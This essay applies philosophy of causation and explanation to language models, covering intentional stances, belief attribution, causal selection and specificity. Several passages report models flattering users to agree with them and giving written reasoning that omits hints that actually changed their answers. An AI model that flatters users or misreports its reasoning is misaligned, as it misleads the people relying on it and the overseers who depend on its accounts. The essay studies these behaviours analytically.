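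The view that reasons cause actions remains dominant, but in *Why are people often rational?* Capraru thinks Davidson's argument for it fails because several philosophers have met his challenge. Capraru defends the view with a different argument, that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. This argument is much weaker for language models. A model's replies could fit good reasons because it learned from people whose reasons caused what they wrote.

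Davidson also noticed a problem for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope might want to be rid of the weight and know that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief might unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would then have caused the action they gave him a reason to take, but he would not have let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the belief and desire must cause it in the right way, which is hard to specify.

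### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

Davidson's argument assumes that there is an agent with beliefs and desires, which many people doubt in the case of a language model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to use such explanations without first settling what goes on inside. He distinguished three *stances* that someone can take towards a system:

- The *physical stance* explains behaviour by how the system's parts interact.
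- The *design stance* explains it by what the system is for.
- The *intentional stance* explains it by the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its position would have.

*Making the "stance" explicit*, a forum post that applies the stances to AI, points out that people can take any stance towards any system, but that the stances differ in how much they explain. Saying that a friend got up because she wanted coffee is very useful, but saying that a thermometer wants to track the temperature adds nothing to saying that this is its function. Similarly, we could say that a model completing a repeated pair "expects" B to follow A again, but this predicts nothing that the two attention heads don't already explain.

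The post also notes that people can use part of a stance. Its author finds it helpful to think of base models as having beliefs but not goals.

*Interpretationism* turns Dennett's advice into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. An explanation is good if it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide range of possible circumstances. Gravity explains a falling apple better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is just as simple and predicts more accurately. But a desire for coffee is a good explanation of a coffee purchase, because an explanation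 in terms of the buyer's cells would be vastly more complicated without a large enough gain in accuracy.

Lederman and Mahowald apply this test to the invention of new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was later executed. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, although the training text presumably never used it for him. One simple explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

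The rival view is that language models are like libraries or printing presses, which transmit what people meant without meaning anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can account for most new sentences, because a model can pass on both the words and the intelligibility of its training text. But a new name can't inherit its reference from earlier uses. They consider whether it could get its reference from the people who rated the model's answers, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the reply. They find the reader the most promising source, but still a doubtful one.

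The conclusion is only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is also thin. It consists of one illustrative reply and the expectation that models could do a second task, naming parts of newly drawn pictures.

If interpretationism is right, a desire to please the user is a pattern in how the model would respond across many situations. This supports counterfactual claims, for example that the model would have answered differently if the user had wanted something else. But the desire may not correspond to any single activation that a researcher could change. It would then explain a reply roughly as a glass's fragility explains why it broke. We learn that an ordinary knock was enough to break the glass, but not what in the glass made it fragile.

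*Representationalism* requires more, because it holds that having a belief or desire means having an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) assess language models by both theories. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether models have stable enough dispositions to act.

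Some evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. However, users set these agents' goals, and many agents keep no memory between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. If slightly rewording a question greatly changes a model's behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

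They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own goals, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different outputs for different users. The second reply makes "it wanted to please the user" a serious hypothesis, but one that is easy to protect from any evidence, because even disagreement can be explained as an attempt to please a user who values honesty. The hypothesis explains something only if we can find out what would please a given user without looking at the model's response.

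### Behaviour that seems irrational

Interpretive explanations usually make an action seem reasonable given the agent's beliefs and desires. When nobody can find suitable beliefs and desires, the action remains a mystery or needs another kind of explanation. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare models that are impressive in some ways and apparently irrational in others with the strange practices that social scientists encounter in other cultures. An observer who calls such a practice irrational may have failed to understand it. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists have developed for such cases, and argue that these also help us recognise when behaviour really is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

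Some models have difficulty counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and this is a good candidate for a non-rational explanation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that the model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. We can therefore explain the difficulty without supposing that the model believes something odd about spelling.

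They also discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the prompt is changed so that the mother dies. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer too quickly.

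Pluralism could become an excuse for choosing whichever explanation fits best afterwards. This is less likely if the explanations make different predictions. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because of how the word is split into tokens, putting spaces between the letters should help, but if it has a false belief about the spelling, spaces should not change that belief.

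### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside the model won't be enough to settle these questions, as representationalists might hope. Suppose a probe can classify sentences as true or false from a model's activations. The model might believe the true sentences, or it might only *accept* them, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. Both states can affect what the model does, and both can occur across many topics.

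Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. To tell them apart in a model, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and observe how the model behaves.

Even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. Friedman and Duede discuss a model that wrote rhyming couplets and represented a word for the end of a line before reaching it, while another candidate word continued to influence what it wrote. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model lacked the commitment that an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan also keep a second one in reserve, and may carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open.

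They draw on a similar argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Scientists had studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce signals over a much smaller area. When they tested such localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

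Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's parameters and standing instructions, its prompt, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. These are interventions too, so the behavioural evidence they produce is causal. But this evidence has the opposite weakness to a probe's, because two different mechanisms can produce the same responses in every context tested. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internals is worth pursuing, but think it is a smaller part of the explanation.

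### Whether training or mechanism rules out a mental explanation

Many people reject interpretive explanations of models altogether because of how models work or how they were trained. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two forms of this argument. In one, mental states are *superfluous* because facts about mechanism or training already explain the behaviour. In the other, such facts *exclude* mental states, for instance because a model has no body and only something with a body can feel pain.

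The superfluity argument works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental explanation is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the explanations usually compete. We don't normally think that an account of someone's nerve cells shows that they had no reason for what they did. Training on next-token prediction doesn't compete with reasoning either, since completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a reasoning task. Training comes earlier in the causal graph, and an ability to reason could be one of the mediators through which training affects the output.

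They accept that the explanations compete in some cases. If a model reports having conscious experiences, the many similar reports in its training text plausibly explain this completely. This case seems to differ from reasoning because a model trained on such text would produce the reports whether or not it was conscious, whereas a model that could not reason should fail on suitably new problems.

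Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only when the two are otherwise equally good. People usually consider the non-mental explanation better because it is simpler, but the training objective alone explains little about any particular output. We can also use a mental explanation to make new predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. If we explain this by saying that the model can work out what other people believe, we should expect it to succeed on other tasks that need this ability.

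A sceptic could answer that their explanation also predicts something, that the model will fail if the story changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, and not from the training objective.

This reply is right. An interpretive explanation easily beats the claim that a model only predicts tokens, but its real competitor is a specific causal hypothesis about a shortcut, which is much harder to beat. Refuting bad objections to the view that models have mental states also isn't evidence that they have them. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only a modest view, on which people's readiness to attribute mental states to models is a provisional basis for attributing undemanding ones such as beliefs, but not consciousness.

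They find exclusion arguments even less convincing, since these rest on disputed theories about what a mental state requires. For example, cognitive scientists have not settled whether consciousness requires a body.

### Models' own explanations

A model's explanation of its own answer is another output, and what caused the explanation may have little to do with what caused the answer. People, by contrast, usually know their own reasons without having to look for evidence, although, as Davidson accepted, they can be wrong.

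Researchers can test whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask the same question with and without the hint, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint. In an early study from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

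In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The hints included remarks that an expert favoured a certain answer. In most cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint.

These experiments are convincing because they establish a cause of the answer independently of what the model wrote about it. An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a model could list everything in the prompt. A thorough test would therefore include hints that had no effect and check that the model did not cite them.

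Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be a cause of the answer, because the network processes that text when it produces the later tokens. To test this, researchers can change a step in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the written reasoning probably didn't cause it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such explanations through training. They fine-tuned copies of a model, and several other models, to answer three kinds of question about the original: which inputs activate a given feature, how patching an activation changes the output, and how removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, changes the answer. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods or from running the experiment.

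The table gives results for the first kind of question, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model to explain. The first score is for features not used in training and measures how closely a description matched an existing one, as judged by another language model. The second is for complete activation vectors and measures how well the description predicted where the model would be active. Higher scores are better.

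| Source of the description | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
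| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped, and a copy of the model did better than a much larger model from the same family. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. However, two closely related models described new features just as well as the copy did, so the advantage may come from having similar internals rather than from looking inward. Li and colleagues report that explanation quality rose with the similarity between the explaining model and the model it explained. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning changes the copy, so it is not strictly explaining itself.

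Answers to the three kinds of question establish different things. A description of the inputs that activate a feature states an association, and it may repeat the errors of the method that supplied the training examples. "Without the hint, the answer would have been C" is a counterfactual that anyone can check by removing the hint. Li and colleagues found that the model's own copy had an advantage on all three kinds of question. But correctly predicting a hint's effect doesn't establish whether the model followed the hint to please the user.

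### Testing whether a model wanted to please

Suppose a user asks a question with two possible answers, B and C, and C is correct. The user adds, "I think the answer is B, and I hope I'm right." The model replies, "The answer is B." Someone says that the model agreed because it wanted to please the user.

There are at least two other explanations. The model may have treated the user's opinion as evidence, as a person might when talking to someone well informed. Or it may have copied the user's answer. The prompt contains "the answer is B", so once the model has written "The answer is", an induction head could raise the probability of B regardless of what the user hopes for. In Davidson's terms, the model might have had a reason to agree without agreeing for that reason.

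To turn the interpretation into a causal claim, we first need a variable. An obvious choice is the answer that the user hopes is right. The intervention is to change this hope while keeping the question and the user's stated opinion the same. The predicted change is that

P(B | do(user hopes for B)) − P(B | do(user hopes for C))

will be clearly above zero. If the model gives B a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the hope makes a difference of 0.5. Other changes to the prompt help to separate the three explanations:

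| Change to the prompt | If it wanted to please | If it treated the opinion as evidence | If it copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives C as their opinion and hopes for C | Switches to C | More likely to choose C | Switches to C |
| The user still thinks it is B, but hopes to be wrong | Less likely to choose B | Little change | Little change |
| The user says that B was a blind guess | Little change | Less likely to choose B | Little change |
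| The user describes B without naming it | Little change | Little change | Less likely to choose B |

The first change, though the most natural to try, can't distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict a move towards C. The results could also be mixed, since a model might be influenced by the user's hopes and also copy. "It wanted to please the user" would then give only part of the cause.

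These tests show whether the user's hope affects the answer, but not what carries the effect inside the model. To find out, a researcher could look for an activation pattern that differs between prompts where the user hopes for B and prompts where the user hopes for C, then patch the pattern from a C prompt into a B prompt. If the pattern carries the effect, the probability of B should fall from 0.8 towards 0.3, even though the prompt still says that the user hopes for B. Patching in the other direction should raise the probability of B.

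A patched activation might change the answer by disrupting the model, just as the desire of Davidson's climber made his hand slip. The researcher should therefore check that the patch does not change other answers when the user has no preference. To support the description "it wants to please", the patch should also affect other ways of pleasing people, such as praising a bad poem. If it affects only agreement about facts, "it tends to agree" would be a better description. Earlier work on persona features gives some reason to think that a broad character trait can have an internal counterpart of this kind.

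The translated interpretation makes a specific comparison and can be shown to be wrong. It can also be connected with training. For example, if people ranked agreeable replies highly during the model's later training, the user's hope should have less effect on a model trained without that preference.

But the effect of a desire depends on beliefs. A model that wanted to please the user, and believed the user valued frankness, would disagree. Treating the desire as a variable that raises the probability of agreement fixes one such belief in advance, and may miss the flexibility that made talk of a desire useful. The desire might also involve different components on different prompts, as many circuits do. Failing to find one shared pattern of activation would then be evidence against a particular account of how the model implements the desire, not against the interpretation itself.

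Some interpretations don't need translating. If the model had written "You may have a point", someone could ask whether this was a real concession or only politeness. The answer depends largely on the rest of the conversation and on how people use those words, and switching off attention heads would not settle it. Similarly, "This model tries to please its users" can be a useful summary of a tendency if it correctly predicts behaviour across many kinds of conversation, whatever is happening inside the model.

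Someone who says that the model agreed *on this occasion* because it wanted to please the user, and not because it copied, is necessarily making a causal claim. The difference also matters in practice, because if the model was copying, it would still answer B after a developer trained it to seek approval less.

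## Choosing which factors to cite as causes

Several causal claims about the same output can all be true. A chatbot might agree with a user partly because the user hoped for that answer, partly because the prompt contained it, and partly because people ranked agreeable replies highly during training. Few explanations cite every cause, so anyone explaining an output has to choose which ones to cite.

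### A list of factors

An introductory article by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains why AI systems do surprising things. It attributes a language model's behaviour to the data, the training goals, the architecture, the system around the model, and the context of the conversation, without choosing among them.

If this is right, it is a mistake to blame all misbehaviour on one kind of cause, such as bad data. But the list rules out almost nothing about a particular output. All five factors would contribute whether a model predicted B or C, so the list can't explain why it predicted B rather than C. Finding a sixth factor wouldn't refute the list either, because CSET says there are others.

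CSET wrote the list to show beginners where to look, and it does that well. Some of the accompanying examples come much closer to causal explanations. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, refused to criticise China's ruling party, but CSET reports that the refusals disappeared when people ran the network without the software around it. If so, the refusals depended on that software. In another example, a program that turned horses in pictures into zebras also gave any rider stripes. CSET thinks that training images with more riders and more varied settings would probably have prevented this, which is a testable claim about the data.

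### Mill's problem and causal parity

Any event depends on an enormous number of factors, but people call only a few of them causes. John Stuart Mill raised this problem in the nineteenth century, and Franklin-Hall describes it in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*. For example, we say that a dropped cigarette started a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed it too. Mill thought that this choice had no scientific basis. The same problem arises for language models. A model could not have produced B without its attention layers, its training text, the prompt and electricity, but we wouldn't normally call the electricity a cause of B.

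*Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber, 2017) distinguishes choosing among causes from finding out whether a factor was a cause at all. For example, when a model has two heads that can each copy B, we may not know which one did the copying. Mill's problem of choosing among causes remains even when we know every cause.

Biologists and philosophers have argued about this problem most in the case of genes. Supporters of *developmental systems theory* object to treating genes as the special cause of how an organism develops, because genes do nothing without the rest of the cell and a suitable environment. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) divides this view, known as the *causal parity thesis*, into three claims: development has many causes, none of them is sufficient alone, and genes do not differ in kind from the others as causes.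 Almost everyone accepts the first two claims, so the dispute is about the third. Supporters of parity call the claim that all causes are equally important a parody of their view.

A similar thesis about language models would be that data, architecture and internals jointly produce an output, and that none of them is the real cause with the others as mere background. Anyone who says that a model's behaviour is "all in the data" denies this, so philosophers' answers in the dispute about genes are worth trying on models.

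### Factors that actually vary

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that the choice can have an objective basis. He starts from the interventionist definition of a cause and applies it to a specific population. Roughly, a factor is an *actual difference maker* for an outcome if both vary in the population and the variation in the factor accounts for at least some of the variation in the outcome. A cause that doesn't meet these conditions is only a *potential difference maker*.

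Franklin-Hall illustrates this with a red-eyed fruit fly. In a population of flies that are alike except for one gene, which gives some of them purple eyes, the gene is the actual difference maker. If we instead compare the fly with genetically identical flies whose eye colour differs because they grew up at different temperatures, temperature is the actual difference maker, even though the fly itself hasn't changed.

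When language models share an architecture but their training texts differ in how repetitive they are, the data may make an actual difference to how well the models copy repeated pairs, but the architecture does not. When one-layer and two-layer models are trained on the same text, the architecture makes an actual difference and the data do not. Neither factor makes an actual difference between one model's responses to different prompts.

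Induction heads can make an actual difference in all of these comparisons, since they vary in strength between models and in activity between prompts. This doesn't make them more important than the other factors, because they vary as a result of differences in the data, the architecture or the prompt. Both these earlier causes and the induction heads that mediate their effects can meet Waters's definition, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

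Which factors count as actual difference makers depends largely on the population chosen. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that researchers are sometimes right to concentrate on genes but denies that Waters has refuted causal parity. Weber objects that some cases have no variation. In an experiment that helped to crack the genetic code, Matthaei and Nirenberg added RNA made of a single repeated base to a cell extract. The RNA did not vary, so it was not an actual difference maker, yet it seems natural to describe its role in making the protein as we would in any other case.

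The same problem arises for a developer who has trained only one model. On Waters's definition, the model's training text is only a potential difference maker until someone trains another model on different text, even though doing so would not change the first model. Actual difference making is a good guide to what explains differences between models, but not to what explains one model on its own.

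### Dials and switches

Woodward, whose definition of causation Waters uses, compares a radio's tuning dial with its on/off switch. The dial has many positions, and each brings in a different station. The switch affects whether we hear a station but has little influence on which one. A cause is more *specific* the more it resembles the dial. Ideally, each state of the cause leads to a single state of the effect, no two lead to the same one, and together they produce every state that the effect can have.

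Suppose a prompt contains the tokens A B and later A again, and a model with two attention layers predicts B. If we replace B with C or D in the prompt, the model predicts C or D, so the token after the first A determines what the model copies. Cutting the connection between the two attention layers stops the copying but does not select another token to copy. Biologists call the first kind of cause *instructive* and the second *permissive*. Calcott (2017) explores whether specificity can explain this difference in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*.

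Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on specificity. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, and two have an entropy of 1 bit. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is then

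H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat marks an intervention on C. The formula measures how much knowing the chosen value of C reduces our uncertainty about E.

Suppose training text can have four levels of repetition, and two-layer models trained on text at each level show no, weak, moderate and strong copying respectively. If the four levels are equally common, H(E) is 2 bits. Knowing the level removes all the uncertainty, so the specificity of repetition is 2 bits. Now suppose all the text is highly repetitive, and half the models have one attention layer and don't copy, while the other half have two layers and copy strongly. The specificity of the number of layers is then 1 bit.

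So far, the data are the more specific cause. But that depends on how common each setting is:

| How common the settings are | Specificity of repetition | Specificity of number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 97% of training texts highly repetitive, 1% at each other level; layers as above | 0.24 bits | 1 bit |
| Training texts as in the previous row; 99% of models have two layers | 0.24 bits | 0.08 bits |

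Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without such a distribution. The distribution also matters in the dispute about genes, where they used the measure to argue that splicing factors, which help determine how a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA, can be about as specific as DNA. Weber replies that biologists care about all the changes that could normally occur, not just those that do, and that DNA is far more specific by this standard.

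Ferreira Ruiz points out another difficulty with specificity. It combines two independent things, how closely the states of the cause and effect correspond and how many states there are. In the example, both factors completely determine the strength of copying. Repetition scores higher in the top row only because it has four settings and the number of layers has two. Dividing repetition and copying into eight levels each would raise the score to 3 bits without changing how the models learn.

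Training data are probably a more specific cause than architecture of much of what a model learns, because a model can learn different names, facts and styles from different texts, while most changes to the architecture can't determine which of these it learns. This is a reason to cite the data when someone asks why a model learned one name and not another, but not in answer to every question.

### Changes that could normally happen

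Weber argues that specificity does not single out genes even within a cell. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and reads the copy three letters at a time. Molecules called transfer RNA match each group of letters with a building block of the protein. Someone who kept the messenger RNA the same but changed the matching at each step could in principle make the cell produce any protein sequence. Transfer RNA is then as specific as the gene, but biologists do not say that it determines the sequence.

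Adding Waters's condition would exclude transfer RNA, because the matching is almost the same in all living things. But it would again exclude genes in cases where nothing varies, such as young red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Weber concludes that Waters's and Woodward's answers don't meet the parity challenge, separately or together.

In a language model, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits is similar to transfer RNA. It has one row for each token, and if a researcher swapped the rows for B and C, the model would predict C wherever it would have predicted B. Rearranging the rows could produce any token from the same prompt, so the matrix is as specific a cause of the output as the repeated pair is. Yet it would be odd to cite the arrangement of the rows to explain why the model predicted B.

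Weber solves this by considering only some of the possible changes. He borrows an example from Hitchcock and Knobe about a student who fails a test. She would not have failed if she had gone to bed instead of drinking until late, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first change is worth considering. In biology, Weber counts an intervention as *biologically normal* if natural processes such as mutation could also cause it and the organism could survive it. Changes to genes often meet both conditions, but changing how transfer RNA matches codons to amino acids would disrupt every other protein in the cell. Of the causes that remain, DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific.

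For a language model, a normal change could be one that might occur in ordinary development or use and produces a working model. Different training text, another layer, a new random seed and a different prompt all qualify. Rearranging the output matrix does not, because it would ruin the model's answers to nearly every other prompt.

Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, criticises Weber because geneticists often learn from abnormal changes they make in the laboratory. The same criticism applies to language models, because activation patching is also abnormal. It seems best to use normality to decide which causes to cite, not which experiments to do. Weber himself allows artificial interventions if a normal process could have produced the same result. Giving an induction head an activation it has on another ordinary prompt comes closer to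 meeting this condition than giving it a value no prompt would produce.

### Stability and the right amount of detail

Causes also differ in *stability*, which is how far their effect persists when background conditions change. The two-step copying mechanism is fairly stable, because it works for random tokens as well as familiar names. The effect of deleting one training document is much less stable, because it depends on which other documents contain the same information. Switching off one induction head has a stable effect on copying only if no other head can copy in its place.

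*Proportionality* concerns how much detail to include. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. The proportional explanation is that the card was red. Saying that it was scarlet is too detailed, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and saying that it was coloured is too vague, because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue one.

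An internal component may be the most proportional cause of a copied token. The full set of activations includes thousands of numbers that could have been different without affecting the prediction, and the whole training text includes far more than copying needs. The explanation "an attention head brought forward the identity of the token that followed the earlier A" leaves out most of this irrelevant detail. But if either of two heads would have been enough, naming one is too specific, and "at least one head was copying", which names neither, is better.

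Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's criteria for finding the right level of explanation favour either explanations that are too detailed or ones so abstract that they are almost empty. For example, "The model was in one of the states that lead it to predict B" fits the outcome perfectly but explains hardly anything. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, revised the definition of proportionality in response to criticism. According to Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, proportionality has been hard to define clearly and consistently, though newer work in information theory offers more precise versions.

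### Getting the most from an explanation

Franklin-Hall's own proposal treats the choice of factors and the choice of detail as one problem. The best explanation is the most economical, meaning that it gives little information but cites factors that make the outcome very stable. She measures the amount of information by how many possible states of the world the explanation rules out. The outcome is stable if, given the factors cited, it would still have happened if much else had been different.

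This would explain why we leave out the oxygen when we explain a forest fire. Oxygen would have been there in almost any similar situation, so mentioning it does little to make the fire more secure. A short explanation of why a model predicted B could be that the pair A B appeared earlier in the prompt and that the model copies repeated pairs. Given these facts, the model would probably still have predicted B if the rest of the prompt had been different. Adding that repetitive training text taught the model to copy makes the explanation longer but B no more secure, because we have already said that the model copies. But if we are explaining the tendency to copy, "it copies repeated pairs" merely restates it, and the training text becomes worth mentioning.

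Franklin-Hall accepts that a brief explanation and a longer, more powerful one can be equally economical. Researchers who want to know how a model copies can therefore reasonably include both attention heads in their explanation and describe what each one does.

Weber objects that this account can't separate messenger RNA from transfer RNA, since a given protein depends equally on both and neither makes it more secure than the other does. The account may have the same difficulty with the repeated pair and the output matrix. It works better for leaving out conditions we can take for granted than for choosing between two causes that must both be just as they are.

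### What the choice depends on

On all these proposals, the best cause to cite depends on what someone wants to explain. Lauren Ross has argued that once scientists have set a practical goal, the facts determine which cause serves it best. More recently, Ross has proposed that biologists select causes by whether they give information about minimal, ideal or more control over the outcome.

Farrell (2023), in *Causal selection in context*, doubts that goals and causes are this independent. One of her examples is phenylketonuria, a disease in which people can't break down phenylalanine, a substance in many foods. The severity of their symptoms varies in fine degrees with how much phenylalanine they eat, but only loosely with which mutation they have. Doctors treat the disease mainly by diet, but biologists still select the gene as its cause. But in tadpoles, researchers explain differences in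 body size by the density of predators, which isn't genetic and affects size in similarly fine degrees. So neither specificity nor actual difference making predicts which causes biologists cite.

Farrell suggests that what scientists try to explain depends partly on which causes their tools can reach. Genetics has good tools, so it produces successful explanations that cite genes, and these lead to more questions about genes. Philosophers who study successful explanations to learn what makes a good cause are therefore using a biased sample. She does not conclude that citing genes is unjustified.

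Research on language models probably has a similar bias. Ablating an attention head takes far less compute than retraining a model, so we should expect more explanations to cite heads than training text, regardless of which matters more. Architecture is also easy to overlook, because most current models use transformers and researchers seldom have very different designs to compare.

Once the question is fixed, some causes answer it better than others. If someone asks why a two-layer model copies and a one-layer model trained on the same text does not, "because of its training text" is a bad answer by any of these criteria. But no criterion makes data, architecture or internals the real cause of behaviour in general, and to that extent the parity thesis holds for language models too.

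### A test for combined explanations

A combined explanation can cite all three factors and still be only a list, such as "the model predicted B because of its training data, its architecture and its internals". To be a causal explanation, it has to state five things. For a two-layer model that copies repeated pairs, they could be these:

1. *An outcome and a contrast.* The outcome is how far the logit of B exceeds that of C, a token that has not appeared in the prompt. The contrast is a smaller lead for B in a model trained on less repetitive text.
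2. *A possible change to each factor.* Researchers could replace the repeated phrases in the training text, block the later attention layer from using the earlier one's output, and remove the induction head's contribution.
3. *The direction of each effect.* All three changes should reduce B's lead over C.
4. *The order of the factors.* Repetition acts during training by strengthening the induction head, and the head then acts on the prompt. The connection between the layers matters at both stages, so it is not a step between them.
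5. *A result that would refute the explanation.* If a model trained on less repetitive text gave B the same lead, repetition would not explain the difference. If most of the extra lead survived a blocking test on the induction head, the text would have worked mainly by another route.

If an explanation states all five things, someone who disagrees with it knows which experiment to do. The explanation can still be false, and how much each factor contributed is a separate question.

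The same test works for explanations that do not cite all three factors. According to CSET, changes to ChatGPT's later training made it more sycophantic in April 2025, and the developer had to restore an earlier version. The outcome is the increase in sycophancy, the contrast is the earlier version, and the proposed cause is the change in training. If the restored version had been just as sycophantic, the explanation would have been wrong. But restoring an earlier version undoes every change made since, so to attribute the increase to one change in the training objective, the developer would have to retrain the model with only that change removed.

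## Assigning weights to the factors

People who accept that training text, architecture and internals all contributed to an output often want to know how much each contributed. Someone might say that a model's copying is 60% due to its training text and 40% due to its architecture. It isn't obvious what would make such percentages true, though they sound more informative than a list of causes.

A causal explanation doesn't need to say what percentage of the result each factor contributed. "The match lit because someone struck it" is a good explanation, although nobody can say how much of the flame came from the striking and how much from the oxygen. It only has to be true that the match would not have lit if nobody had struck it. How much difference a factor makes is not the same as its share of the result, but it can still be useful to know, for instance when a developer has to choose between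 collecting better text and changing the network.

### Four kinds of model

Suppose researchers train models on text with or without repeated phrases, and with one or two attention layers. They test how often each kind of model completes a repeated pair correctly. The tokens come at random from a set of ten, so a model that guesses is right 10% of the time. These success rates are invented:

| | One attention layer | Two attention layers |
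|---|---|---|
| No repeated text | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Repeated text | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Repeated text helps the one-layer model slightly, perhaps because the model learns to favour tokens that have already appeared in the prompt. Adding a second layer doesn't help without repeated text. With both, success is 0.80 higher than with neither.

Removing the repeated text from the best model lowers success from 0.90 to 0.10, a loss of 0.80. Removing the second layer instead lowers it to 0.20, a loss of 0.70. The text therefore seems to account for 100% of the 0.80 gain, and the layer for 88%.

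Both losses are correct, but they add up to 1.50, nearly twice the gain. Removing either factor loses the 0.70 of the gain that requires both, so adding the losses counts that 0.70 twice.

### Forces that add and causes that interact

In some cases, we can assign each cause a share of the effect. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer this because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. Suppose that gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared, and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, for a total of 5. Gravity contributes 3 whether or not the electrical force is present, so we can call its share 60%.

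Genes and environment don't combine in this way. Northcott (2006) points out in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that even Einstein's genes would not produce high exam scores without a suitable environment, and that no environment would produce them without genes. Sober concluded that there is no single scientific way to apportion causal responsibility, because different sciences understand the problem differently.

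In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) illustrates the difference with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick makes no sense. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, a single event cannot be divided between them, even in principle.

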